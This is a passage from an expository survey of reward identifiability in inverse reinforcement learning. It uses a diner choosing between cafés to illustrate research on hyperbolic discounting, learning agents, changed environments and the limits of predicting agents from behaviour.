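These theorems describe worst cases, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. In the booking example, rewards had to be about 100 for an error of 0.01 to be worth one good meal. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer who has good reasons to exclude some rewards may avoid the problem. For example, if the soft-optimal diner from the previous section cares only about where she eats, assuming a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the inferred reward for being at A from 2.44 to 2.75, an error of about an eighth. The observer still correctly infers that she prefers A.

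### Diners who change their minds

All these results assume a fixed discount factor, which economists call *exponential* discounting. Many experiments suggest that people discount *hyperbolically*, so that a reward $t$ days away counts for $1/(1+kt)$ of its size. As the delay grows, the reward's value falls steeply at first and more slowly later.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym membership to show how non-exponential discounting can reverse a person's preferences. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. Suppose the person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + kt$, with $k = 1$. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks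 worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

Such a person's behaviour depends on how they deal with their own inconsistency. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan, buying the membership and exercising. A *naïve* agent buys it expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and never buys it. If an observer assumed that the naïve agent was optimal and discounted exponentially, and that going home was worth nothing, they would have to conclude that the agent enjoys buying the membership itself.

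The same bias can look like a preference for the familiar. Suppose the diner has never been to B, and that trying it would take effort she values at −0.5 and bring her a benefit of 0.8 the next day. With $k = 1$, trying it today is worth −0.5 + 0.8/2 = −0.1, so she goes to A. Trying it in three days is worth −0.5/4 + 0.8/5 = 0.035, so she plans to go then. If she is naïve, she will put it off again when the day comes, and never go. An observer who knows these values but assumes exponential discounting at 0.9 would value trying B at −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.22. To explain why she stays at A, this observer would have to add a reward of at least 0.22 for keeping to her usual choice, although she gets no such reward.

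Knowing that she discounts hyperbolically would prevent this mistake but not remove all the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of soft-optimal versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents determines their rewards up to a modified form of potential shaping, at least when the task always ends within a fixed number of steps. The remaining ambiguity can matter if the observer uses the recovered reward to plan for the person with consistent, exponential discounting. Unless the two kinds of discounting treat the first step of delay in the same way, in nearly every environment of this kind another reward explains the same behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting, even with unlimited data.

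### How bad is it in practice?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached both a pessimistic and an optimistic conclusion. They considered an observer who picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable under an assumed planner.

Hong and colleagues' pessimistic theorem applies when the agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any record of behaviour, there is a possible human who differs from the observer's model by as little as you like, yet the squared error in the reward inferred for that human is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this human by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the record. Hong and colleagues think a real model's errors are unlikely to fall on exactly those actions.

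The optimistic theorem requires the planner to respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. A number $c$ measures how strongly this condition holds. The average squared error in the reward is at most $2/c$ times the KL divergence (a standard measure of difference) between the person's real choices and those the observer's model predicts. A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems violate the condition.

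Their experiments supported the optimistic view. On small grids, they simulated agents that were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. They also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues tried to infer the pad's position from this behaviour, using models that ranged from a nearly perfect player to an accurate copy of the human players. The closer the model was to the real players, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

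Skalse and Abate object that the theorem measures the distance between the numbers that define two rewards, and that two rewards can be close by this measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to its assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. In the experiments, the observer had to infer only one number, such as the reward for reaching a goal or the position of the pad.

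The optimistic theorem could apply to the diner if the observer assumed that she cared only about food, but its guarantee would weaken as she settled. For a soft-optimal diner with $\lambda = 1$, $c$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ that the observer considers possible, where $p$ is the share of left turns. If the observer allows for shares up to 90%, $c$ is 0.09 and the multiplier $2/c$ is about 22, but for shares up to 99.9% the multiplier is about 2,000.

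If the observer also allows for a taste for familiarity, no single reward best fits a settled diner's behaviour. The theorem then no longer applies, no matter how good the model of her errors is.

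## Does watching an agent learn reveal more than watching it once it has settled?

Most of the observers so far have watched an agent that had finished learning. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, also asked whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". A learner tries options that it later gives up, and how long this takes depends on how bad each option turned out to be. A diner who gives up on café B after a week probably liked it much less than a diner who keeps going back to check it for a year.

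### What the worse café can reveal

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) defined an *inverse bandit* problem, in which an observer infers rewards from the choices of someone who is still discovering their own preferences. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) worked out how accurately an observer can do this. The observer sees every choice but none of the rewards, and tries to estimate each option's average reward. Because behaviour can't reveal a constant added to every reward, the observer must either already know the best option's average or estimate only the differences between options. Few researchers have worked on the problem. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) mentions only one earlier work that tackled it directly, which is neither of the two papers above.

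Guo and colleagues proved that exploration limits what any observer can learn. If the agent tries an inferior option $n$ times on average, the observer's average error about that option is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},\, 1\right).$$

This holds for good-or-bad rewards whose averages lie between 0.25 and 0.75, as they do at the two cafés. Strictly, the error must be this large either at these cafés or at some alternative pair. (Otherwise an observer who always answered "0.5" would be a counterexample, being exactly right about B.)

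After 100 lunches, 29 of them at B, the error for the upper-confidence-bound diner is at least 0.012. After 10,000 lunches, about 310 of them at B, it is at least 0.0036, and after 100,000 it is at least 0.0028. A thousand times as many lunches make the minimum error only about four times smaller, because she hardly visits B any more.

A limit of 0.0036 is also optimistic. Someone who shared all 310 meals at B and averaged them would typically be off by about 0.028, and an observer who never sees the meals is unlikely to do better.

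### Reading the gap from the last visit

The diner's visit counts are enough to rank the cafés, but not to measure the gap $\Delta$ between them. An observer could count her visits to B over $T$ lunches and solve the earlier formula, $n_B \approx 2\ln T/\Delta^2$, for $\Delta$, but the constant 2 depends on how the agent explores. If the diner's exploration bonus were twice the standard size, she would eventually make four times as many visits to B, and an observer who assumed the standard bonus would infer a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.2. Guo and colleagues show that an estimate based on one constant for all agents has an error that never shrinks, however long the record.

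Some learners reveal almost nothing about the gap. Suppose the diner picks a café at random for her first 464 lunches and then always goes to the one with the better average. Both her random lunches and her later ones look the same whether A is slightly better or far better. The observer learns which café she preferred, but not by how much. To estimate the gap, the observer needs an agent that explores for longer when the options are close in value.

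One such agent alternates between the cafés until one is clearly worse, then drops it for good. In the version that Guo and colleagues studied, she drops B when its average falls behind A's by twice a margin of error, $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$, where $T$ is the number of lunches she plans for and $n$ is the number of visits to each café. So the two averages must have differed by about twice that margin at her last visit to B. With 10,000 lunches planned, the observer infers a gap of about 0.2 if she dropped B after 1,842 visits, and about 0.4 if she dropped it after 460.

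The upper-confidence-bound diner never drops B completely, but the same idea works. Just before her last recorded switch from B to A, B had the higher score, and soon afterwards A did, so the scores must have been nearly equal. Each score is an average plus a bonus, which means that A's lead in average reward was about the same as B's lead in bonus:

$$\hat\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_B}} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_A}}.$$

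With 310 visits to B and 9,690 to A, this is 0.244 − 0.044 = 0.20, so the observer has recovered the size of the gap without seeing any meals.

Guo and colleagues proved that both estimators come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible accuracy, but for a gap of 0.2 the guarantee applies only after about 15,000 lunches. In simulations with two options, preferences were easier to estimate for agents that lost more reward by exploring. With four options, the worst options were the hardest to estimate because the agents tried them least. The estimators also worked on simulated battery experiments in which a program chose among 20 charging methods, and longer records gave better estimates of how long the batteries would last.

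### Beliefs instead of payoffs

The estimators above don't apply to agents that choose at random in proportion to their beliefs, and people often randomise. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study such agents and try to recover what the agent *believes* about its options instead of their true averages. An unlucky diner may believe that A is only slightly better than B, and that belief determines her next choice.

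The best-known method of this kind is *Thompson sampling*. The diner has a range of plausible averages for each café. Each noon she draws one number at random from each range and goes to the café with the higher number. She therefore goes to A with the same probability that she gives to A being better. Petriconi and colleagues use a close approximation that an observer can invert. For two cafés and bell-shaped beliefs, one version gives

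$$\text{believed gap} = z\,(\sigma_A + \sigma_B),$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure how unsure she is about each café, and $z$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with the probability that she goes to A. Her uncertainty depends on how often she has been to each café, not on how good the meals were, so the observer can calculate it.

Suppose her initial uncertainty about A and B has a standard deviation of 1 each, and the quality of a meal has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 60 visits to A and 40 to B, $\sigma_A$ is 0.064 and $\sigma_B$ is 0.079. If she now goes to A with probability 0.8, then $z$ is 0.84 and she believes A is better by 0.12. The true gap is 0.2, so she has probably been lucky at B or unlucky at A.

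The calculation becomes unstable as she settles. With the same uncertainties, raising the estimated probability from 80% to 81% adds 0.005 to the inferred gap, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.039. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the agent didn't choose its most frequent option and both options still had a reasonable probability.

The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, and a single turn at the corner is not enough to do that. One solution is to watch an agent that updates its beliefs only occasionally, and count its choices between updates. Petriconi and colleagues simulated this with four options, 20,000 rounds and updates every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rounds. Longer intervals gave more accurate probabilities but slowed the agent's learning. Excluding more of the lopsided rounds made the calculation more stable but left fewer rounds to use. When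 the observer knew the probabilities exactly and the agent followed the assumed rule, the calculation recovered the agent's beliefs exactly.

They also tried the calculation on Thompson sampling and two other methods that don't quite follow the assumed rule. With two or four options, Thompson sampling gave the smallest errors. As the agents settled, the share of usable rounds fell towards zero. The error averaged over all rounds also fell, but mainly because the settled rounds dropped out of the calculation, not because the observer's estimates improved.

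In another test, the observer was wrong about how unsure the agent had been at the start. This error distorted the observer's inferences most in the early rounds, which are also when the agent's choices reveal the most, and mattered less as the agent gathered experience.

### From one policy to the next

An agent learning in a larger environment changes its whole policy rather than just dropping options, and an observer can try to infer the reward from these changes. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Learning from a Learner* with Bob, who speaks no Japanese and watches his friend Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob tries to work out what counts as winning from how her play improves, and hopes to play better than she does.

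Jacq and colleagues assume that each new policy favours the actions that were most valuable under the previous one:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)/\lambda\right).$$

An observer who knows the environment, the discount factor, $\lambda$ and two successive policies exactly can recover the reward up to potential shaping. In a small grid world, the two observed policies scored −19.7 and 0.7, but an agent trained on the recovered reward reached the maximum of 5.7. The method also worked fairly well when the observer saw only samples of behaviour and assumed the wrong $\lambda$. After training on the recovered reward, the observer outscored three of the four kinds of learner. The exception used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and scored 4.0 to the observer's 3.7.

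This is useful to someone who wants to outperform a beginner, but the remaining ambiguity is the same as for a settled soft-optimal agent. Shaping doesn't change any of these improvements, so watching more of them doesn't reduce the ambiguity. Suppose the diner starts by turning left on half of all days. Whether she gets 2.20 for turning left or 2.44 for being at A, her next policy is to turn left on 90% of days. The other three rewards in the earlier table also produce the same learning.

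Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that real learners, including people, often get worse before they get better. They assume only that the agent adjusts its policy in the direction in which its expected reward rises fastest. For a diner who thinks only about today's lunch and turns left with probability $p$, each adjustment to the logarithm of her odds $p/(1-p)$ is

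$$\eta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is her learning rate. With $\eta = 1$ and a gap of 0.2, she moves by 0.05 when $p$ is 50% but only 0.002 when $p$ is 99%. The observer divides by $p(1-p)$ to find the gap, so the same error in measuring her adjustment does 25 times as much damage at 99%. An agent that has reached its best policy makes no adjustments and gives this method nothing to work with.

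Ramponi and colleagues recovered the rewards of four kinds of learner in their own grid world, though not all of the learners followed the rule their method assumes. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one of the four and needed more observations for two others. But watching an agent learn doesn't reveal shaping either, because shaping doesn't alter which changes to the policy increase the expected return.

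Ramponi and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) replace the features with a neural network. Their observer groups consecutive attempts at a task into bundles and treats each bundle as if it came from a single policy. Larger bundles contain more data, but the agent changes more within each one. On a seven-by-seven grid with bundles of 15 attempts, a policy trained on the recovered reward did as well as the original agent. The observer could recover the rough shape of the reward from the first 750 of 5,000 attempts, although its estimates were less reliable for squares the agent rarely visited.

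### Learners who go by experience

The learners in the theorems above know, or act as if they know, how valuable each action is under their current policy. A newcomer has only her own experience to learn from, and her reactions to it can reveal differences that shaping otherwise hides. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives a simple example in which an agent chooses between two actions, each equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. A settled agent has no reason to prefer either action, so an observer can't infer its taste in fruit from its choices. A learner who likes apples tends to repeat an action after it produces an apple and to switch after a banana. An observer who sees the fruit can infer the preference from these reactions.

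Giles and Chan then built an environment with four candidate rewards that differed only by shaping. Once settled, the agent behaved the same way under all four. When the agent was learning and its choices were fairly consistent, the observer became practically certain of the right reward within 500 attempts.

The same thing can happen at the corner. Suppose the diner estimates the value of each turn from her own experience, starting from zero, and one day she turns right, going from A to B. If her reward is 2.20 for turning left, she earns nothing that day, and the next time she is at A she is equally likely to turn either way. If her reward is instead 2.44 for being at A, she receives it that day and credits it to the right turn, so next time she turns right with a probability of 92%. Both diners eventually turn left 90% of the time, but they make different mistakes early on.

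This depends on both diners starting with expectations of zero. If the diner who likes being at A had arrived expecting 2.44 from either turn there, she would make the same choices every day as the diner who loves turning left and arrived expecting nothing. The observer can tell the two rewards apart only by knowing what the diner expected on arrival.

Learners were more informative in only some of these simulations. On a five-by-five grid, the observer inferred more from a learner when choices were noisy, but more from a settled agent when they were consistent. In randomly generated environments, each attempt by a learner usually revealed less than one by a settled agent, but its attempts together revealed more. Giles and Chan explain that a settled agent keeps answering one informative question, while a learner answers many questions that are each less informative.

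The grid had 25 possible rewards, so the observer started by giving the right one a probability of 4%. An observer who assumed that a learner had already settled had barely raised that probability after watching 181 attempts. The diner's apparently growing preference for A came from the same mistake. An observer who mistook a settled agent for a learner did about as badly. Errors about the details of learning usually did less harm. For example, when a setting that controls how the agent assigns credit was 0.5, the observer could assume any value from 0 to 0.8 and still give the right reward a probability of at least 20%.

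The observer was most often misled by the agent's earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. Rehearsal removes this error, but it also removes the exploration that a better model could have used. The experiments did not involve people, so it is uncertain how well such models describe human learning.

### Could early lunches separate familiarity from good food?

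Every method here replaces an assumption about how a settled agent chooses with one about how a learner learns.

| Method | What the observer needs to know about the learning | What the observer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The exploration rule and its settings | The gaps in average reward |
| Petriconi and colleagues | The approximate rule, the agent's initial uncertainty and the noise in rewards | The gaps the agent believes in |
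| Jacq and colleagues | That each policy improves on the last in a particular way | The reward, up to shaping |
| Ramponi and colleagues | That the policy moves in the direction of higher reward | Weights on listed features |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | The update rule and a small, known learning rate | A reward for each state |
| Giles and Chan | The learning rule and the starting estimates | A probability for each candidate reward |

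An observer who makes a wrong assumption about how an agent learns may see a preference for the familiar where there is none. Suppose the upper-confidence-bound diner values a good meal at 1 and gets an extra 0.1 at A because she knows the place. She visits B less often, and an observer who applies the formula to her last switch infers a gap of 0.3. If the observer has eaten at both cafés and knows that the food accounts for 0.2, familiarity is a reasonable guess for the other 0.1. But a diner who cares only about food would visit B just as rarely if her exploration bonus were a third smaller than the standard one, and the observer would wrongly infer a fondness for A. If the observer knows the form of the bonus but not its size, Guo and colleagues' method still gives the ratios between gaps, such as "C is twice as far behind A as B is", but these can't be used to find the extra 0.1 from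 familiarity.

An observer who can see the meals has better evidence. The quality of each lunch is partly luck, so some newcomers to B get a good first meal and others get a bad one. B is equally familiar to both groups because they have been there equally often. If those who got a good meal return sooner, the food must matter to them, since a diner who cared only about familiarity would return just as readily after a bad meal. The test works only early on, because after 9,690 lunches at A, one bad meal lowers the diner's average by less than 0.0001, and nobody could detect her reaction.

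The test can show that food matters, but it can't rule out that familiarity matters too. A newcomer who goes straight back to A after a bad meal may like the place, be acting out of habit, or remember that her last ten meals there were good. One diner also provides few comparisons, because she visits B only about 29 times in her first 100 lunches. The observer would learn more by watching many newcomers for a few weeks than by watching one for years.

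## Does watching an agent in changed environments settle the question?

A diner who turns left every day may like the left street or café A. As long as the left street leads to café A, she never has to choose between them. An observer who can change where the streets lead can make her choose, and in good conditions, observing her in two environments is enough to determine her reward function almost completely. Habits and mistaken beliefs can still produce the same choices as a preference would, so the observer has to pick the change carefully.

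### Which ambiguities can new environments remove?

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied optimal agents whose rewards depend only on the state, and divided the ambiguity of IRL into two parts. *Scale ambiguity*, which they call representational, arises because doubling every reward, or raising every reward by the same amount, doesn't change an optimal agent's behaviour in any environment. *Experimental ambiguity* arises because any one environment gives the agent only some of the choices it could face. For example, an agent in a maze might always take the shortest path to square X, which passes through square Y. It may care only about X, or it may also get a smaller reward at Y. If new walls put X eleven steps away and Y only four, and the agent now goes to Y, the observer learns that Y is rewarding and something about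 how the two rewards compare.

Amin and Singh then asked how quickly an observer could remove the experimental ambiguity with complete control over where each action leads. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Pair off the states, and let the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. Each experiment eliminates half of the candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
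2. For every other state, let the agent choose between staying there for good and a gamble between the best and worst states. Change the odds and repeat.

Suppose the diner likes café A best and a third café, C, least. If she chooses B over an even gamble between A and C, but chooses the gamble when the chance of A rises to 75%, then B's reward is between 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. Ten such choices narrow the range to about 0.001. The observer can test all the states at once, so about 20 experiments would measure 100 states to within 0.01.

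No number of experiments can rule out an optimal agent that is indifferent to everything, since such an agent might behave in any way. The procedure also misses rewards for actions. If "left" means staying and "right" means moving, a diner who cares only about turning left will stay at whichever café she is at. The observer will correctly conclude that she likes the cafés equally, but will not discover that she likes turning left.

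Most experimenters can choose only from a limited list of environments. Amin and Singh suggest picking the one that would rule out the most candidate reward functions in the worst case, and prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. They also tested how much can be learned from a single environment, using ten-by-ten mazes with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Even the best of over a thousand combinations of maze and settings gave an average error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square.

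### Swapping the streets

Cao and colleagues allow rewards for actions as well as states, but assume a soft-optimal agent with a known $\lambda$. One policy leaves the value of every state free, as their earlier theorem showed. If the observer sees policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in two environments and the reward is the same in both, then for every state and action

$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] = \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')].$$

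The unknowns are the values $v_1$ and $v_2$. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant, or show that no single reward explains both policies. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test that a computer can run to check whether they differ enough. With $n$ states there are $2n$ unknown values. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy, so one degree of freedom always remains and the observer needs exactly $2n - 1$ independent equations. The paper extends the test to any number of experts, each acting in a different environment.

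As before, the diner has two states, one for each café, so the observer needs three independent equations. Swapping the streets, so that left leads to B and right leads to A, provides them. Write $x$ for her extra reward for turning left and $y$ for her extra reward for being at A. With $\lambda = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the logarithm of her odds of turning left is

$$x + 0.9y \ \text{ before the swap}, \qquad x - 0.9y \ \text{ after it.}$$

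She turned left on 90% of days before the swap, so the first expression equals 2.20. If she turns left on 30% of days afterwards, the second equals −0.85, and solving the two equations gives $x = 0.68$ and $y = 1.69$. In that case, she likes both the street and the café. If she cared only about café A, she would turn left on 10% of days after the swap.

If she cares only about turning left, nothing changes. To see why, take the action-familiarity reward $f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ and the equation that any soft-optimal agent's value function must satisfy:

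$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]}{\lambda}\right).$$

If $V = 0$ in every state, the exponentials become $\pi(a \mid s)$, which add up to 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the equation holds. The layout of the streets affects the equation only through $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, which is zero wherever the streets lead, so $V = 0$ is the solution under every layout. The diner therefore still chooses each action with probability $\exp(f(s,a)/\lambda) = \pi(a \mid s)$, and would turn left on 90% of days even if both streets led to B.

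Instead of changing the layout, an observer can sometimes compare two people with different discount factors. The reward for turning left comes at once, while the reward for being at A comes a day later. A less patient diner, with a discount factor of 0.5, would turn left on 90% of days if she liked the street but on only 77% if she liked the café. Rolland and colleagues give the condition for this to work, which the corner satisfies, and show that the same condition makes a state-only reward unique in a single environment. But the two people must have identical tastes, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that without already knowing their tastes.

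A small change to the environment helps much less than a swap. If an alley between the streets meant that turning left led to café A on 90% of days and turning right led there on 10%, the diner who likes café A would turn left on 85% of days, compared with 90% for the one who likes the street. In theory this difference identifies the reward, but it is smaller than a typical sampling error after 25 days. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies don't produce large errors in the reward.

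### Rewards that no change of environment can reveal

Some environments contain a variable, such as the weather, that changes regardless of what the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is then enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. The diner may love sunny days or hate them, but she can't make the sun shine, so her choices don't show which.

This affects one kind of familiarity, the kind that grows with each day since she moved to the city, whichever street she takes. If she enjoys the whole neighbourhood more as she gets used to it, rearranging its streets will not reveal that.

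The ambiguity does not always harm predictions. Rolland and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid where wind blew it about. The observer never recovered the true reward, but after watching experts under four distributions of wind, it could work out the best policy for a new one. In general, a reward inferred from some environments works in another if watching an expert there would not rule out any more candidate rewards. In a model of a firm with randomly changing productivity, the observer could recover the reward exactly if it knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment.

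### When the corner is missing

A diner who turns left out of habit will also keep turning left after the swap, at least for a while. To tell her apart from a diner who values the left street, the observer has to remove the cue that triggers the habit and see whether she makes an effort to get the familiar option back.

Suppose the streets stay swapped and the diner spends a month working across town, where she never passes the corner. Each morning she can pay a small fee to be driven at noon to the start of whichever street she chooses. If she doesn't pay, the driver picks one at random. A diner who values her usual walk should pay for the left street, even though it now leads to the worse café. One who turned left only because she was standing at the corner has no reason to pay for either.

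These two tests don't distinguish liking A's food from liking A as a place, so the table includes another test. In it, the streets return to their original layout and the cafés swap cooks and menus, with a notice on both doors.

| Why she used to turn left | Streets swapped | No corner, streets still swapped | Cooks and menus exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | Turns right | Pays for the right street | Turns right |
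| A familiar place, café A | Turns right | Pays for the right street | Turns left |
| A familiar action, taking the left street | Turns left | Pays for the left street | Turns left |
| Habit | Turns left | Pays for neither | Turns left |
| Avoiding an unknown menu | Turns right | Pays for the right street | Turns right |

The entries describe what she does on most days if she has only one motive and knows about the change. The top and bottom rows are identical, but the friend's offer to order at B and replace any bad meal can distinguish them.

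Paying for the left street is good evidence that she values it. Refusing to pay is weaker evidence of habit, because she may like the walk but not enough to cover the fee, or she may dislike the unfamiliar process of booking a ride. Her refusal would be stronger evidence if the observer knew that she pays similar fees for other things she mildly enjoys. Psychologists have run related tests on people and animals by moving them or making a reward less attractive.

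### Caution about risk

An agent may also keep choosing the option it knows because its results vary less. Standard IRL methods assume the agent cares only about its average total reward, so they treat caution as part of the reward. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) separates caution from reward. Its agent adds up its rewards, applies a *utility function* to the total, and maximises the average utility. If the utility function flattens as the total grows, the agent is averse to risk. The paper assumes the observer already knows the reward and wants to learn the utility function.

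Watching the agent in one environment is again not enough. Suppose lunch at A is always worth 5 euros to the diner, while lunch at B is worth 10 or 2 with equal probability. If she chooses A, she gives up a higher average for certainty, but she could be fairly or extremely cautious. The observer might be able to tell which only if B's better lunch improved to 14 euros, because a fairly cautious diner might then switch to B. Lazzati and Metelli prove that utility functions that explain the same behaviour in one environment can predict entirely different behaviour in another. They also prove that seeing all the agent's optimal policies for every possible reward and every possible set of transitions would identify the utility function uniquely, but no experiment could collect that much data.

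A simpler check is to remove the randomness from the environment. The utility function then has no effect on behaviour, because a higher total always has a higher utility. A diner who avoided B only because its meals varied would no longer have that reason if B guaranteed a lunch worth 6 euros.

Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a small decision problem with money as the reward. Ten made choices that depended on how much they had already earned. Most IRL models assume that an agent's choices depend only on its present state, so an observer using one would misread people like these.

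### Choosing what to watch

Demonstrations are often expensive, so the observer should choose environments that reveal the most about the reward. Villin and colleagues' method starts by watching the expert in each available environment in turn, until the estimated reward is good enough to show which parts are still uncertain. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal the most about those parts. At the original corner, more days give a better estimate of $x + 0.9y$ but no information about $x - 0.9y$, so the method would soon pick the swapped streets.

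After the initial phase, the expected loss from using the inferred reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, regardless of how many environments are available. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows $\lambda$. If the expert is less rational than assumed, an extra error remains, proportional to the reward the expert loses.

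An observer may also be able to ask questions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with other kinds of feedback, such as asking a person which of two courses of events they prefer. Demonstrations narrowed the candidates most when there were only five pieces of feedback, but comparisons did so when feedback was unlimited. A comparison could help with the diner, because the observer could ask whether she would rather be at A or B today, given that she will make the same turns from tomorrow. Her turns in the original layout can't answer that question.

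Larian and colleagues nevertheless show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their algorithm, written for a teacher who already knows the right reward, first picks environments that rule out different candidate rewards, then picks feedback within them that takes little effort to give. A learner taught this way did better in new environments than one whose teacher spread the same effort evenly.

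Sometimes the observer can't change the environment and has to act on what is already known. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss, and uses that loss to measure how uninformative the data are for a particular purpose. For example, suppose an assistant chooses the diner's street and knows only that $x + 0.9y = 2.20$ and that she dislikes neither the left street nor café A. In the original layout, going left is best for every $x$ and $y$ that fit these facts, so the worst-case loss is zero. After a swap, the same facts are nearly useless, because even the safest rule, a daily coin toss, could leave her 1.10 a day worse off on average.

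### What the agent believes about the change

The predictions in the table assume that the diner knows what has changed. If the cooks exchange places without telling anyone, a diner who cares only about food may never find out. Suppose she has stopped exploring and goes wherever her average has been better. Her averages are 0.7 over 9,690 lunches at A and 0.5 over 310 at B. After the swap, A's meals are good only half the time, but after another 10,000 lunches there, her average for A is still about 0.6. She therefore keeps turning left, as a diner attached to the place would.

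Partial knowledge is harder to detect. After the street swap, a diner who likes the left street and café A equally, with $x = 0.9y = 1.10$, turns left on 50% of days. A diner who cares only about café A but forgets the swap on half the days does the same. An observer who applies the theorem to the second diner will find a reward that fits both layouts perfectly, and will wrongly conclude that she likes the left street.

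Another layout might expose the mistake. If both streets led to A, the first diner would turn left on 75% of days, and the second would turn left on 70% if she again forgot the change half the time. It would take several hundred days to tell these apart with any confidence. The new layout might also change how she chooses. She may pay more attention in strange surroundings, or become confused and choose more randomly. The theorems don't allow for this, because they assume the same planner in every environment.

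Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far an agent's unknown beliefs limit predictions about it. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and acts as if it had a model of causes and effects that correctly predicts what each decision leads to in the observed environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their results and the utility it receives. They ask whether the observer can rule out any decision in a new environment.

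In a simple case, the diner's utility is 1 for a good meal and 0 for a bad one, and the regular cooks at both cafés work on the same 90% of days. At A, 68% of all days have both the regular cook and a good meal; at B, 45% do. The cafés then announce that the regular cooks will work every day. She has never seen what they would produce on their former days off, so she could believe anything about those meals. In the worst case for A, she expects all of them to be bad at A and good at B, which gives good meals on 68% of days at A and 45% + 10% = 55% at B. A is still better, so the observer can rule out B. If the cooks had worked on only 60% of days, with figures of 45% for A and 30% for B, she might expect as little as 45% from A and as much as 70% from B, and the observer could rule out neither.

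In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Doctors then want to use it on patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models fit all the AI's past experience. One predicts that the new treatment would succeed for 80% of these patients and the old one for 20%, while the other predicts 40% and 80%. Given the data, the new treatment's advantage under the AI's internal model could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so nobody can predict which treatment the AI will choose.

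Watching the agent in several environments can tighten these bounds. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data were.

The range in the medical example widens under weaker assumptions. It runs from −0.55 to 0.88 if the AI's beliefs about the observed environment may be slightly wrong, and it also widens if the AI pursues its own idea of health, which usually but not always agrees with the measured one. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, the range runs from −1 to 1 and the data are useless. An observer who wants to know whether the diner values familiarity as well as food is in a similar position, because good meals may be only part of what she wants. The bounds also require data on every decision, so they can't be calculated for a diner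 who has never been seen at B.

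## How do researchers separate habit from preference in people and animals?

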